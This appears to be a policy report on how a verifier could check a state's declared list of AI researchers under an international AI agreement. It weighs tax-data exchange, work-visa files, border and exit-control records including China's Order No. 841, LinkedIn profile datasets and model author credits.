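### Clauses for a new agreement

An AI agreement would need its own legal basis for exchanging these records, though it could use the data formats and secure networks that tax authorities already have. Negotiators would have to address each ground on which the invented state could now refuse to share them.

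| Obstacle today | Clause that would remove it |
|---|---|
| States exchange records only for tax or social security purposes | Each state must supply records that are relevant to checking a personnel declaration |
| States may refuse speculative requests about unnamed groups | The verifier may ask about everyone who works for a given employer, or who has left one, without giving grounds for suspicion |
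| States may opt out of sharing social security data | The duty covers tax and social insurance records, with no opt-out |
| Only tax officials may use the answers | A named verification body may receive them, and nobody may use them for any other purpose |
| States may withhold state secrets | A state that withholds a record must offer another check, such as an interview with the person |
| Domestic law makes disclosure illegal | The agreement takes effect only after each state has changed its tax secrecy law |
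| Foreign data often lack a usable tax number | The list gives each person's tax and social insurance numbers |
| Answers can take six months, and the person may receive a warning | States answer within weeks and do not tell the person first |

General data protection law would impose further conditions. States would probably also fight hard over the limit on how the data could be used, because a file showing where a rival's AI researchers work and how much they earn would be valuable to recruiters and spies. Under the Council of Europe convention, a state that withdraws remains bound by the secrecy rules for as long as it holds the data. An AI agreement would need at least that much protection.

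Under the convention, a state that receives tax information that seems to conflict with its own records must tell the state that sent it. This is sensible when both states want to correct a mistake, but a verifier that had to report every discrepancy at once would give a cheating state time to change its story. The agreement should therefore let the verifier investigate first.

The duty to answer should also apply to every party, not only the state whose list is being checked. Suppose the invented state says that twelve of the 300 people who left its AI companies have moved to Canada. Canadian tax records, which the invented state cannot alter, could show whether the twelve really have jobs there.

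## What do visas, border crossings and exit controls reveal about AI researchers?

Any of the twelve who are not Canadian citizens or permanent residents would probably have needed a work permit before starting a job in Canada. To get one, they would have told Canadian officials who was hiring them, for what job and at what salary, and shown their qualifications. Work-visa files therefore contain much of what tax records lack, and the government that holds them is usually not the one whose list is being checked. But they cover only people who move abroad, and a state can reduce that number by restricting who leaves.

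### What a work-visa file contains

The H-1B, for jobs that require a degree, is the best-known American work visa for skilled staff. To hire a foreign researcher on this visa, an AI company first files a labour condition application with the Department of Labor, promising to pay at least the going rate. The application lists the job title, an occupation code, the salary and the address of the workplace. It does not name the worker, and one application can cover several people.

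The company then petitions the immigration agency, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, for a named person. The petition contains the researcher's date of birth, nationality, passport number, degree and field of study, and usually comes with a letter that describes the job in detail. A researcher who is still abroad must also apply to a consulate for a visa. The visa application form requires five years of past employers, with job titles and dates, and every school or university attended since the start of secondary education.

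The O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability", produces the most detailed files. Applicants who have not won a major international prize must offer at least three of eight kinds of evidence, including smaller awards, scholarly articles, original contributions to the field, work as a reviewer, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. Most also submit letters from experts explaining why their work matters. Lawyers write these petitions to impress, so a verifier should expect them to exaggerate the applicant's importance, but can still learn more from them than from a job title chosen to attract no attention.

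Employers who want to keep a foreign worker permanently often go through permanent labour certification, in which they show that they could not find a qualified American. Prominent researchers can skip this step because some permanent residence categories for outstanding scientists do not require it.

### What the public can see

The US government publishes a good deal of this information, and Britain publishes a little. None of the releases names a worker.

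| Public data | What one entry describes | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| US labour condition applications | A job: employer, title, salary and workplace | O-1 holders and students; some applications never lead to a hire |
| US permanent labour certifications | A job, and in files from before a 2023 change of form also the worker's nationality and university | Scientists who qualify without certification |
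| H-1B Employer Data Hub | An employer's approved and refused petitions in one year | No job titles or salaries |
| H-1B records released under freedom of information law | One registration or petition | Only the lotteries held from 2020 to 2023 |
| UK register of licensed sponsors | An employer that may hire foreign workers | No jobs, salaries or number of workers |

The freedom of information release comes closest to a list of individuals. Bloomberg News sued the immigration agency for its H-1B lottery records and published them in 2024. Entries for people whose employers later filed a petition include year of birth, nationality, field of study, employer, job title and pay. A small laboratory might have only one Bulgarian physicist born in 1991, so someone with a second source could often work out who an entry describes.

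A foreign verifier can use all these data without asking the United States for anything. If an unfamiliar company applied to hire ten machine-learning researchers at $400,000 each, the verifier could ask why the company was not on the American list. The search would be complicated because many AI companies call both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". Counting applications would not give a headcount, because employers file new ones when workers extend their visas or move to another city. The salaries listed also leave out shares.

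The British register of visa sponsors lists more than 100,000 organisations, with the town and the type of visa each may sponsor. It could show that an obscure institute has permission to recruit abroad, which might justify a closer look. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, also holds an unpublished certificate for each sponsored worker with the person's name, job, salary and workplace.

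Citizens and permanent residents are missing from all of these sources. A researcher who becomes a permanent resident drops out of the H-1B data even if their job stays the same. Foreign graduates in technical subjects can work in the United States for up to three years on their student visas, so many start at an AI company before it files an H-1B petition for them. The lack of data on citizens matters most for a secret government project, because American security clearances go almost entirely to citizens and a classified team might include no visa holders. China has few foreign AI researchers, so visa records would miss most researchers there too.

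### American visa changes since September 2025

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026, according to NPR's *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100K fee on new H-1B visas* (2026), and in July an appeals court refused to let the government enforce it during the appeal. The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reports that the president still extended the requirement to 21 September 2027. The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a $103,265 fee through the ordinary rule-making process, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

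The largest reported effect of the $100,000 H-1B fee so far is on companies that matter little for checking a list of AI staff. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) mentions a 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. That would sharply reduce the number of foreign programmers in the data even if AI laboratories hired as many as before. Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) gives the annual supply as 65,000 ordinary visas and 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, which would go to a different mix of employers.

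How well visa records cover AI researchers probably depends on where they were when the company hired them. The immigration agency did not apply the original fee to people who changed status inside the United States, so a foreign student finishing a doctorate at Stanford should still appear in the H-1B data. A company hiring someone in Zurich has a reason to use the O-1 instead, or to offer a job in its London office. The O-1 takes the researcher out of the public American data but leaves a better file in the government's archive, while the London job puts the file in Britain. A fall in an American laboratory's H-1B applications after 2025 therefore would not show that it was hiring fewer foreigners.

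### Passenger data and border records

Airlines give governments two kinds of data about international passengers. Advance passenger information includes the name, date of birth, nationality and document number from the passport, and the route of the flight. The passenger name record is the booking, which may include contact details, the form of payment, the travel agent and companions on the same reservation. Neither has a field for the passenger's employer, although a company email address or company credit card can reveal it.

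Governments collected these data to find criminals and people who overstay. Under a 2016 directive, special units in EU countries may use booking data only to fight terrorism and serious crime. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that they generally may not keep data for more than six months on passengers with no apparent link to either. An EU-US agreement limits American use of European booking data mainly to fighting terrorism and serious transnational crime.

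The EU's Entry/Exit System records border crossings by visitors from outside the EU who come for up to 90 days in any 180. It does not cover EU citizens or foreigners with residence permits. The 29 participating countries began using it in October 2025 and had until April 2026 to introduce it at every external border crossing. It stores each visitor's passport details, a facial image, usually fingerprints, and the date and place of each entry and exit. Countries keep this data for three years after the visitor leaves, or longer if they have no record of an exit. Border, visa and immigration officials can use the system for their work, and police can search it in cases of terrorism or serious crime.

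The EU's Entry/Exit System would record a British Google DeepMind researcher's three-day trip to Paris, but not the researcher's employer. It would not record a French colleague on the same train. Visitors who need a visa, including Chinese citizens, leave a more detailed record, because applicants for short-stay European visas give their occupation and employer, and a separate EU database stores both.

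Border records are a good way to test claims about where somebody went. If Canada has no record of a permit or an entry for one of the twelve people who supposedly moved there, the invented state's explanation is probably false. The United States and Canada already combine their records. Each sends the other its entries at their land border, and the other records them as exits, so neither has to rely on its own record of departures. They do this for immigration and customs, and Canada also uses the data to check who qualifies for some benefits.

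Border records would do little to help find the sixty, who work at home. The rules just described also do not allow officials to search the data for a missing AI researcher, so an agreement would have to add that purpose.

### Order No. 841

China has the most developed exit controls of any leading AI power, and it recently extended them. Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841, a 19-article regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), lists the regulation's aims as orderly administration and the protection of travellers' rights and of national sovereignty, security and development interests.

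The rule on technology in the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism's English translation, 2026) is Article 4. It applies to a Chinese citizen who violates rules such as those on export control or the import and export of technology "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The commerce ministry and other central departments "may decide to deny the person permission to leave the country".

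The same article also allows exit bans after detention for passport fraud or illegal border crossing, and after unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security. Those bans last between six months and three years. Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that the technology ban has no fixed time limit.

A ban under the technology rule requires a violation. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the order does not create a new system of exit approvals. China's internet regulator has also tried to reassure the public by describing the targets as people involved in illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

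Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts and reasons for it and how to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. In those cases, a researcher might learn of the ban only at the airport.

The order itself would give China a file on each person it bans, but not a roster of AI researchers. Other parts of the order will produce more records. Article 3 lets officials demand documents and electronic data from travellers to confirm their identity and reason for travel, and makes whoever writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy. Song and Guan expect officials to compare passport use, travel history and household registration across databases. The underlying law already provides for a single information platform that the relevant departments share, according to the text in *中华人民共和国出境入境管理法(中英文)*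 (Beijing Foreign Studies University, 2023).

Companies may also write their own lists of important staff. Song and Guan advise them to sort staff into groups, such as core technical staff, people on sensitive projects and routine business travellers, and to keep written records of pre-trip checks. They name AI research staff among those who need particular attention. A company that follows this advice will have a file showing which employees it considers central to its technology, which is closer to what a verifier wants than its payroll records.

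### The reported travel approvals

Separate, less certain evidence concerns AI staff who have broken no rule. On 26 May 2026, two months before China published Order No. 841, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to require some AI staff, including founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. According to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a syndicated copy of the report, officials were adding people to a list based on their importance to the country rather than just their rank or employer. Previously, some AI engineers had to report trips but not necessarily wait for permission.

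China had long imposed similar restrictions on nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, observes that extending them to private AI firms was new. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that started at DeepSeek.

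On 28 September, Bloomberg reported a further extension of the travel restrictions. According to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？* on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, some senior people in AI and semiconductors had learned that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials planned to extend the restrictions to more people over time. The restrictions did not ban all travel, and it was unclear whether they applied to the families of everyone subject to them.

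All of this comes from people Bloomberg did not name. Ghosh (2026) noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify the May report. Neither the industry ministry nor the two companies answered Bloomberg's questions. The many other articles mostly repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they add little independent support. The practice is plausible because it extends an older one, but its scale is unknown.

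A better-known case is Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and which Meta agreed to buy for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two of its co-founders from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale. The next month Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. Order No. 841 cannot have been the legal basis for the ban, because it took effect six months later. In its analysis *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, reads the new Article 4 as providing a clear legal basis for such bans in future.

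The move to Singapore also created records that China does not control. Foreign professionals need a work pass there, and the application lists the employer, the job, the salary and the applicant's qualifications. If China omitted a former Manus engineer from its list after the engineer returned home, Singapore's records could still show the engineer's previous job.

### Fewer trips and a ready-made roster

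If the reports are accurate, China already keeps some of the names that a personnel declaration would contain, for its own purposes. Officials who approve trips need to know whose trips require approval, whether they store the names in the border computer or rely on employers to enforce the rule. An agreement could require every state with such a system to give the verifier its roster to compare with the list.

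A state's exit-control roster would differ from its list of AI staff even if the state were honest. A roster based on importance to the country would include chip executives, investors' favourite founders and perhaps spouses, but leave out junior researchers whom an agreement might cover. The state could also remove its hidden team from the copy of the roster it hands over.

The restriction would be harder to hide from researchers and their families, who know whether the researchers need permission for a holiday in Thailand. A verifier with the right to interview staff could ask who approves their trips abroad and who holds their passports. In the invented state, a maintenance engineer who needs a ministry's clearance to travel abroad would be worth a second interview.

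Travel controls also deprive the verifier of evidence. When a trip does not happen, foreign governments have no record of a visa application, booking or border crossing, and there is often no conference appearance to check either. Innocent people's records are missing too, which makes the guilty harder to pick out.

Suppose four in ten people with AI expertise in the invented state visit the neighbouring country each year, while the hidden team never goes. Of the 300 people who left the declared AI companies, 60 are on the hidden team and 240 are not. If travel in one year has no bearing on travel in the next, about 86 of the 240 would still have made no visit after two years. The neighbour could therefore narrow its inquiries from 300 people to 146, including the 60 on the hidden team. If travel approvals cut the yearly share of visitors to one in ten, about 194 of the 240 would have made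 no visit, and the neighbour would be left with 254 names, only 46 fewer than it started with.

An unused visa could be a small clue. If the neighbour issued a researcher a visa for a conference in May but has no record of them arriving, it could ask the organisers what happened. Illness and cancelled budgets would explain most such cases.

### How much of a career a visa archive could reconstruct

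The United States probably has the largest archive for checking another state's list. If one of the sixty spent eight years there before going home, the American files might look like this.

| Year | What the researcher did | What American files would contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Started a doctorate in California | Earlier schools and degree, the new university, subject and funding |
| 2021 | Joined an AI company, still on a student visa | The company's name and address, and the start date |
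| 2022 | Moved to an H-1B at the same company | Job title, salary and a description of the work |
| 2024 | Went home to a declared AI company | A departure, with no reason given |
| 2025 | Came back for a conference on a visitor's visa | The declared company as current employer, the American one as previous employer |
| 2026 | Joined the hidden institute | Nothing |

The archive would show the researcher's education and every employer up to 2025, but not the next job, which is the one the state wants to hide. It could show that someone with the right skills worked for a declared AI company in 2025 and is missing from the 2026 list. That would not prove an omission, but it would be a good reason to ask where that person went.

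Most members of a hidden team would have thinner files than this. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution. If the sixty resembled them, the United States would have detailed files on about fifteen. It might know something about others who came only for a conference, since even a visitor's visa application includes five years of employment history.

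The archive would be more useful if officials could search it by employer. They could find everyone who had named one of the invented state's AI companies on a visa application since 2021, including people who never published a paper. The American form also requires the names of supervisors at previous jobs, so one applicant's file can identify colleagues who never applied. Officials would then have a list of current and former AI staff compiled independently of the declaring state.

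The accuracy of a visa record depends on what the applicant wrote. Lying about something important can bar a person from the United States for life, which encourages honesty, but consular staff can rarely confirm a job in another country. Some applicants also have reason to hide the facts a verifier needs. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's military, so an applicant who had worked for one might omit the job or describe it vaguely.

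Files also go out of date at different rates. Chinese citizens with ten-year American visitor visas must renew an online enrolment, which includes questions about employment, every two years to keep travelling to the United States. Somebody who has stopped travelling has no reason to renew it, so their employment details may be out of date.

American law keeps visa records confidential but lets officials use them to administer and enforce US laws. If Congress passed a law that provided for checks on foreign states' staff declarations, American officials could probably search visa records for that purpose. Sharing the records with an international body would need separate permission, so at first each state might have to search its own records and report only the names that do not match the declaration.

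## How well do LinkedIn-style profiles identify frontier AI staff?

A verifier without access to visa files can still look people up on LinkedIn, where more than a billion members publish their career histories. A profile usually gives a job title, which most tax records lack, and LinkedIn covers citizens who never travel as well as foreigners. But profiles are optional, and members can write more or less what they like.

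### How profiles become a dataset

Members enter their employers, job titles, dates and education, and some add skills and descriptions of their work. Data companies use automated programs called scrapers to collect the public pages and check them periodically for changes. They clean the data and sell it to investors, recruiters and researchers.

Revelio Labs, an American company whose data many economists use, describes how it cleans profile data in *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025). It removes accounts that look fake, for example because the name contains digits or the member has few connections for someone so senior. It merges duplicate profiles and links different spellings of an employer's name, such as "BofA" and "Bank of America". Software then matches each person's title, job description, skills and career history to the closest of the US government's occupation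 descriptions, none of which is for frontier AI researchers.

Cleaning the data can also remove the people a verifier is looking for. Revelio's public employment statistics leave out military personnel, the self-employed and anyone whose employer has fewer than five visible profiles. If only four of the sixty hidden researchers in the invented state named their institute on LinkedIn, all four would be missing from these statistics. A verifier should therefore buy the individual profiles and filter them itself.

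### Finding a thousand experts among 3.27 million employees

In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for people at IT consultancies who could do technical work on AI safety. Like a verifier, they had to find a few skilled people in a very large workforce.

The researchers gathered company names from a business database, research papers, AI conferences and their own contacts. They screened 2,121 companies and kept 403 that seemed to offer machine-learning consulting. These companies had 3.27 million employees on LinkedIn, most of them at a few very large firms such as Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services.

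Schons and colleagues looked for people who could, among other things, build and train a language model like GPT-2 from scratch. Two reviewers independently read 585 LinkedIn résumés, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and judged that 153 met this definition. The researchers used these judgements to test two automatic methods.

One method searched for profiles that mentioned machine learning, then narrowed the results by requiring terms such as "research scientist" or excluding terms such as "customer" and "certificate". A second method used language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to read whole profiles and accept or reject each person. A statistical model then combined three keyword filters with the three language models and allowed for their tendency to make the same mistakes.

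| Method | Experts it found | Non-experts it wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, excluding unsuitable terms | 41% | 10% |
| Keywords, also requiring research terms | 30% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 17% |
| All six combined | 79% | 7% |

The results probably overstate how well the keywords work, because the team chose them from 421 of the résumés it used for the test. The test also measured agreement with people who had read the same résumés, not whether the candidates could train a model.

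The final estimate was 1,121 experts, about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The team had run language models on only about 250,000 profiles, because the largest companies were too big to include. For those companies, it simulated individual results from keyword counts.

Wrongly accepting 7% of non-experts among 3.27 million employees would mean roughly 240,000 false matches. Schons and colleagues therefore had to start with an assumption about how common experts were, rather than just count the profiles that passed. They assumed that experts made up on average 10% of staff at companies with fewer than 100 employees, falling to 0.1% at those with more than 10,000.

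These assumptions fail badly at AI companies. The method estimated that Anthropic had nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low. They attribute the error to the assumptions and to not having run a language model on Anthropic's profiles. They did run the models on OpenAI's profiles, and each model accepted between 397 and 845 of about 6,500 people, but the combined estimate was only 96, about a fifth of the number of people credited on GPT-5. For Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, the estimate was zero out of 67.

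Suppose a verifier applied the combined method to 100,000 technical workers in the invented state, all with honest profiles and including the hidden sixty. It would flag about 47 of the sixty and some 7,400 other people. The verifier would need another clue, such as past employment at a declared AI company, to narrow the list.

### AI skills without an AI job title

Searching by job title would produce fewer false leads but miss many more people. *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2025) cites LinkedIn figures of about 90,000 people with AI job titles and more than 800,000 with machine-learning skills, a ratio of about nine to one, although the ratio in the abstract is twenty to one.

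Most of the larger group probably do not work on frontier AI. The study counted people as having hidden AI skills if they had a technical degree, some sign of having deployed AI systems, and at least two skills from a set that included Python and Kubernetes. Programmers also use both for plenty of ordinary software. The study checked its classification only by looking at samples of profiles.

Title searches also cannot separate researchers from engineers at the AI companies that call both "member of technical staff".

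### Who has a profile

The best check on LinkedIn's coverage comes from the Netherlands, where the national statistics office compared LinkedIn with official student and job registers. *Insights into career outcomes and skills of Dutch graduates* (Bowley, Ó Muineacháin and colleagues, 2019) found that LinkedIn covered 71% to 77% of people who finished a master's degree at a research university between 2010 and 2014. For bachelor's graduates of more vocational institutions, coverage rose from 48% to 56% over the same period. These percentages come from comparing totals, so they do not show whether individual profiles were accurate.

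Coverage also varied by industry. About 13% to 14% of the graduates on LinkedIn reported a job in information and communication within a year, compared with 7% in the official data. Health workers were much less likely to appear on LinkedIn. This pattern helps a verifier, because AI researchers tend to be highly educated and work in a well-covered industry.

Seniority is harder to assess. Bowley and colleagues cite a World Bank study that found LinkedIn members in rich countries were on average five years younger than the workforce. Junior AI staff may therefore be easier to find than people who built their careers before LinkedIn existed and no longer need to advertise themselves.

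Revelio's US sample contains about 104 million profiles, roughly 65% of the US workforce. In other countries, coverage depends heavily on how widely people use LinkedIn. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which uses Revelio's data to follow technical staff, excludes companies headquartered outside the Americas and Europe because coverage elsewhere is thinner.

Profile data can cover a workforce well and still be inaccurate about short-term changes. The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* compared Revelio's estimates of jobs gained or lost each month with official US figures for 2022 to 2025. Revelio correctly identified whether employment had risen or fallen in about 90% of months, but its estimate was within 25% of the official number in only 23% of months. A verifier should be cautious about a sudden fall in an AI company's headcount on LinkedIn.

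### Late updates and rewritten careers

A job change takes time to appear in a profile dataset. The member has to update the page, which Revelio says people can be slow to do, especially after a layoff. A scraper then has to revisit the page. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gap of 58 days between visits in Revelio's American data.

The Dutch comparison gives some idea of how many jobs appear on LinkedIn late or never. Among graduates who did not continue studying, 77% of those with vocational bachelor's degrees and 82% of those with master's degrees listed a job or internship there within a year. The official employment rates after one year were 87% and 89%. Some of the difference comes from definitions; for example, the official data left out emigrants.

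Members also edit the entries for jobs they have left. Bloom and colleagues, two of whom work at Revelio, reconstructed about 29 million American profiles month by month from August 2020 to January 2026. About one member in five had changed the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it. The share was nearly one in three in technology and 71% among AI product managers. The median change came more than four years after the person left the job.

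Many members reworded old jobs on their profiles to sound more relevant to AI. Profiles collected in 2026 listed about 30% more 2022 jobs with AI-related wording than profiles collected in 2022. A verifier who used only current profiles to identify past AI staff would include some people who added this wording later.

Older copies of profiles solve this problem and also show what members have removed. Members who edit past jobs almost always add fashionable terms, so removing "language models" from an old job description is unusual. If twenty people did this shortly before leaving the invented state's declared AI companies, the verifier should investigate. It would first have to rule out a technical fault, since a collection error in June and July 2024 made it look as though many members had removed words from their profiles.

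### One person and one organisation

A profile is decent evidence of where an honest person works. *Asking for LinkedIn Accounts Over Answering Survey Questions* (Sinibaldi, 2025) examined accounts that about 400 people had volunteered in a US Census Bureau survey. About 95% showed a current job that matched the survey answer, though the matching was lenient. Only 42% gave a title, a start date and a description of the job. People who volunteer their accounts probably keep them more up to date than most.

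A matching profile from before the agreement is useful evidence that the state has listed someone correctly, because the person wrote it without knowing that a verifier would read it. A profile created after the agreement is weaker evidence, since a state could ask its staff to write one. A verifier can infer very little from a missing profile, and a profile that names a different employer may just be out of date.

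Profiles can also help narrow a search for people the state left off its list. Suppose three quarters of the 300 people who left the invented state's declared AI companies have profiles, including 45 of the 60 hidden researchers. A year later, four fifths of the others with profiles have added a new employer, while the hidden researchers have changed nothing. The verifier could provisionally set aside those 144 people and concentrate on the remaining 156, who include all 60 hidden researchers. This would stop working if the state told its hidden researchers to add false jobs to their profiles.

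A headcount requires less detail, and anyone can get a rough one cheaply. LinkedIn lets advertisers choose an audience by employer, job title and place, and shows its approximate size before they pay. *A Practical Guide to LinkedIn Advertising Reach Data for Social Science* (Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo, 2026) explains how researchers can count members of a profession this way without seeing any names. If the invented state listed 200 engineers at a laboratory and LinkedIn showed 500 people there with engineering titles, the verifier would have good reason to ask about the difference. Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo warn that the method does not work for professions that depend on anonymity, such as spying, and it would not work for a secret AI team either.

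Errors in matching company names can distort these counts. Schons and colleagues' data show 22,000 employees at Microsoft, about a tenth of the number the company reports. The data also show 87,000 at a Japanese company called WA, probably because the search included people who work elsewhere.

Revelio corrects for missing profiles by scaling up its counts after comparing them with the headcounts in companies' regulatory filings. This works for large listed companies but makes the result less independent of the employer. An obscure state institute publishes no such filing, so the verifier would not know whether 12 visible profiles represented 15 employees or 150.

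### China without LinkedIn

LinkedIn opened a Chinese version in 2014 and had more than 50 million members in the country by 2021. It then replaced the service with InCareer, a job-listings app with no social feed, which it closed in August 2023. Many old profiles remain, but engineers who work only with other people in China have little reason to update them or create new ones.

Staff who keep a LinkedIn profile are probably unrepresentative. The many DeepSeek researchers who have never studied or worked abroad have the least need for one, so a verifier would find a larger share of those who have returned from abroad, whom foreign visa files already cover better.

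Statistical corrections may not remove this bias. Outside the United States, Revelio Labs estimates the chance that someone has a profile by multiplying a figure for their occupation by a figure for their country. This assumes that occupation changes that chance by the same proportion in every country. If Chinese AI researchers with foreign contacts are much more likely to use LinkedIn than their compatriots, the correction will give them too much weight.

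Megvii, a Beijing company best known for facial recognition, illustrates the difficulty. Schons and colleagues found 428 of its employees on LinkedIn, but the company reported more than 2,000 when it applied to list its shares in 2019. The three language models the researchers used accepted 34, 65 and 107 of the profiles, while the final estimate, based on keywords, was seven.

Maimai, the closest Chinese equivalent to LinkedIn, says it has more than 100 million users. Users can confirm their employer with evidence such as a work email address, and many post anonymously about their company. Their complaints about a reorganisation might reveal a new team that is missing from official sources. Maimai also publishes reports on AI hiring and pay, which could help a verifier estimate the size of the industry but not check names.

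Foreigners would struggle to collect Maimai's profiles in bulk. The app reserves much of its content for registered users, and Chinese data law restricts the export of personal information. Scraping is also legally risky in China. In 2016 a Beijing court ordered Maimai to compensate the social network Weibo for taking its users' data. Most importantly, the Chinese government could order Maimai to change or remove profiles, so the profiles would be a weak check on China's own list.

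### Job advertisements

A job advertisement describes the kind of worker an employer wants, which sometimes reveals what the employer is building. A state institute that advertised for an engineer to keep training runs going across thousands of chips would attract attention even if it listed everyone on its payroll as a maintenance worker. Advertisements may also give the location, team and salary.

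Job advertisements are a weaker signal than profiles because they don't name employees. An employer may hire ten people from one advertisement, or nobody. Advertisements also exaggerate the size of some occupations. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate* (2025) found that computing and management made up a much larger share of American job advertisements than of actual employment. In a Richmond Fed comparison, estimates from LinkUp, which collects data from employers' websites, had a correlation of 0.53 with official monthly job changes, against 0.69 for Revelio.

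A secret team can recruit by approaching people privately instead of advertising. Old job advertisements are more likely to help, because the institute may have posted them before it had anything to hide.

### Who can obtain the data

Universities can subscribe to Revelio's worldwide database through WRDS, a research data service run by the Wharton business school, and companies can buy similar data. A verifier could probably get access too, if the seller's terms and privacy law allow it. LinkedIn forbids scraping in its user agreement and has sued several data companies.

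The best-known case began in 2017, when hiQ Labs sued LinkedIn to keep its access to public profiles, which it used to predict which employees might leave their jobs. A federal judge ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ, as Fortune's *LinkedIn Suffers a Big Legal Setback Over Data* (2017) reported. An appeals court upheld the order in 2019 and again in 2022, reasoning that collecting public pages probably did not break the federal law against computer hacking.

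In November 2022, however, the same judge, Edward Chen, found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. The two outcomes are compatible because a company can break a contract without committing a computer crime.

A later ruling was more favorable to scrapers. In January 2024 Chen decided that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, which supplied profiles to Schons and colleagues, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. This suggests that the law may treat collecting pages anyone can see differently from using an account to see more. The difference matters a great deal for LinkedIn, which shows much less to visitors who have not logged in.

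LinkedIn's recent lawsuits are against companies that it accuses of using fake accounts. In January 2025 it sued Proxycurl, which sold profile data. Proxycurl closed that July, and its team wrote in Nubela's *Proxycurl Shuts Down. Thank you* (2025) that fighting a company with the money of Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner, was not worth it even if Proxycurl were in the right. The case was settled, so the legal arguments were not tested. According to Social Media Today, a court order required Proxycurl to delete all the LinkedIn data it had obtained without permission and to send the order to its customers.

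In October 2025 LinkedIn sued another seller, ProAPIs, for allegedly creating millions of fake accounts. ProAPIs charged customers thousands of dollars a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn’s War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter* (2025). A verifier that depended on such a seller could suddenly lose its archive of old profiles, and with it the evidence of what people had written before the agreement.

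Getting the data directly from LinkedIn would be safer, and LinkedIn records exactly when a member made each change. The World Bank's partnership with LinkedIn is a limited precedent, as it lets Bank staff apply for detailed data on individual countries. Checking a list would require names as well as totals, so an agreement would have to give the verifier access to both. It would also have to account for LinkedIn being an American company. China would have little reason to trust LinkedIn's data on an American list unless it could compare the data with older copies held outside the United States.

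## What do papers, patents and model credits reveal?

When a company publishes a paper about a new model, it often names everyone who worked on the model. The company decides whom to credit, whereas people write their own LinkedIn profiles. The list ties each person to an employer, a model and a date, so it is unusually direct evidence that they work on frontier AI, or did until recently.

Suppose companies in the invented state had credited 40 of the 60 hidden researchers on models released before the agreement. The state could not withdraw those credits, and the verifier could see at once that the 40 were missing from the state's list and ask where they had gone.

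### Who gets a credit

A company can credit almost anyone. In addition to the totals given earlier for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, Baker and colleagues counted the people each company marked as core contributors. Zegart and Johnston (2025) did similar counts for DeepSeek's papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

| Model | People credited | Smaller group within the credits |
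|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 287 | 85 core contributors |
| Llama 3 | 529 | 222 core contributors |
| Gemini | 1,254 | 712 core contributors |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 197 | 150 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 194 | 18 core contributors |

Core contributors make up 57% of the names credited for Gemini and 9% of those credited for DeepSeek-R1. The companies evidently use "core contributor" differently, so an agreement could not use the term to define who belongs on a state's list.

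The other 47 people credited on DeepSeek-V3 labelled data or worked in business and compliance. If the agreement covered only technical staff, China could properly leave all 47 off its list. DeepSeek's first paper instead named 53 people, mostly data labellers, separately from its 86 authors. Forty of those 53 became authors of later papers. A verifier who compared only the author lists would have mistaken this change in crediting for new hiring.

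Credits can also leave out important people, such as the Microsoft engineers who supported GPT-4's training infrastructure. A secret project would need similar engineers, and a verifier who relied on credits would not have their names.

### Credits published in 2026

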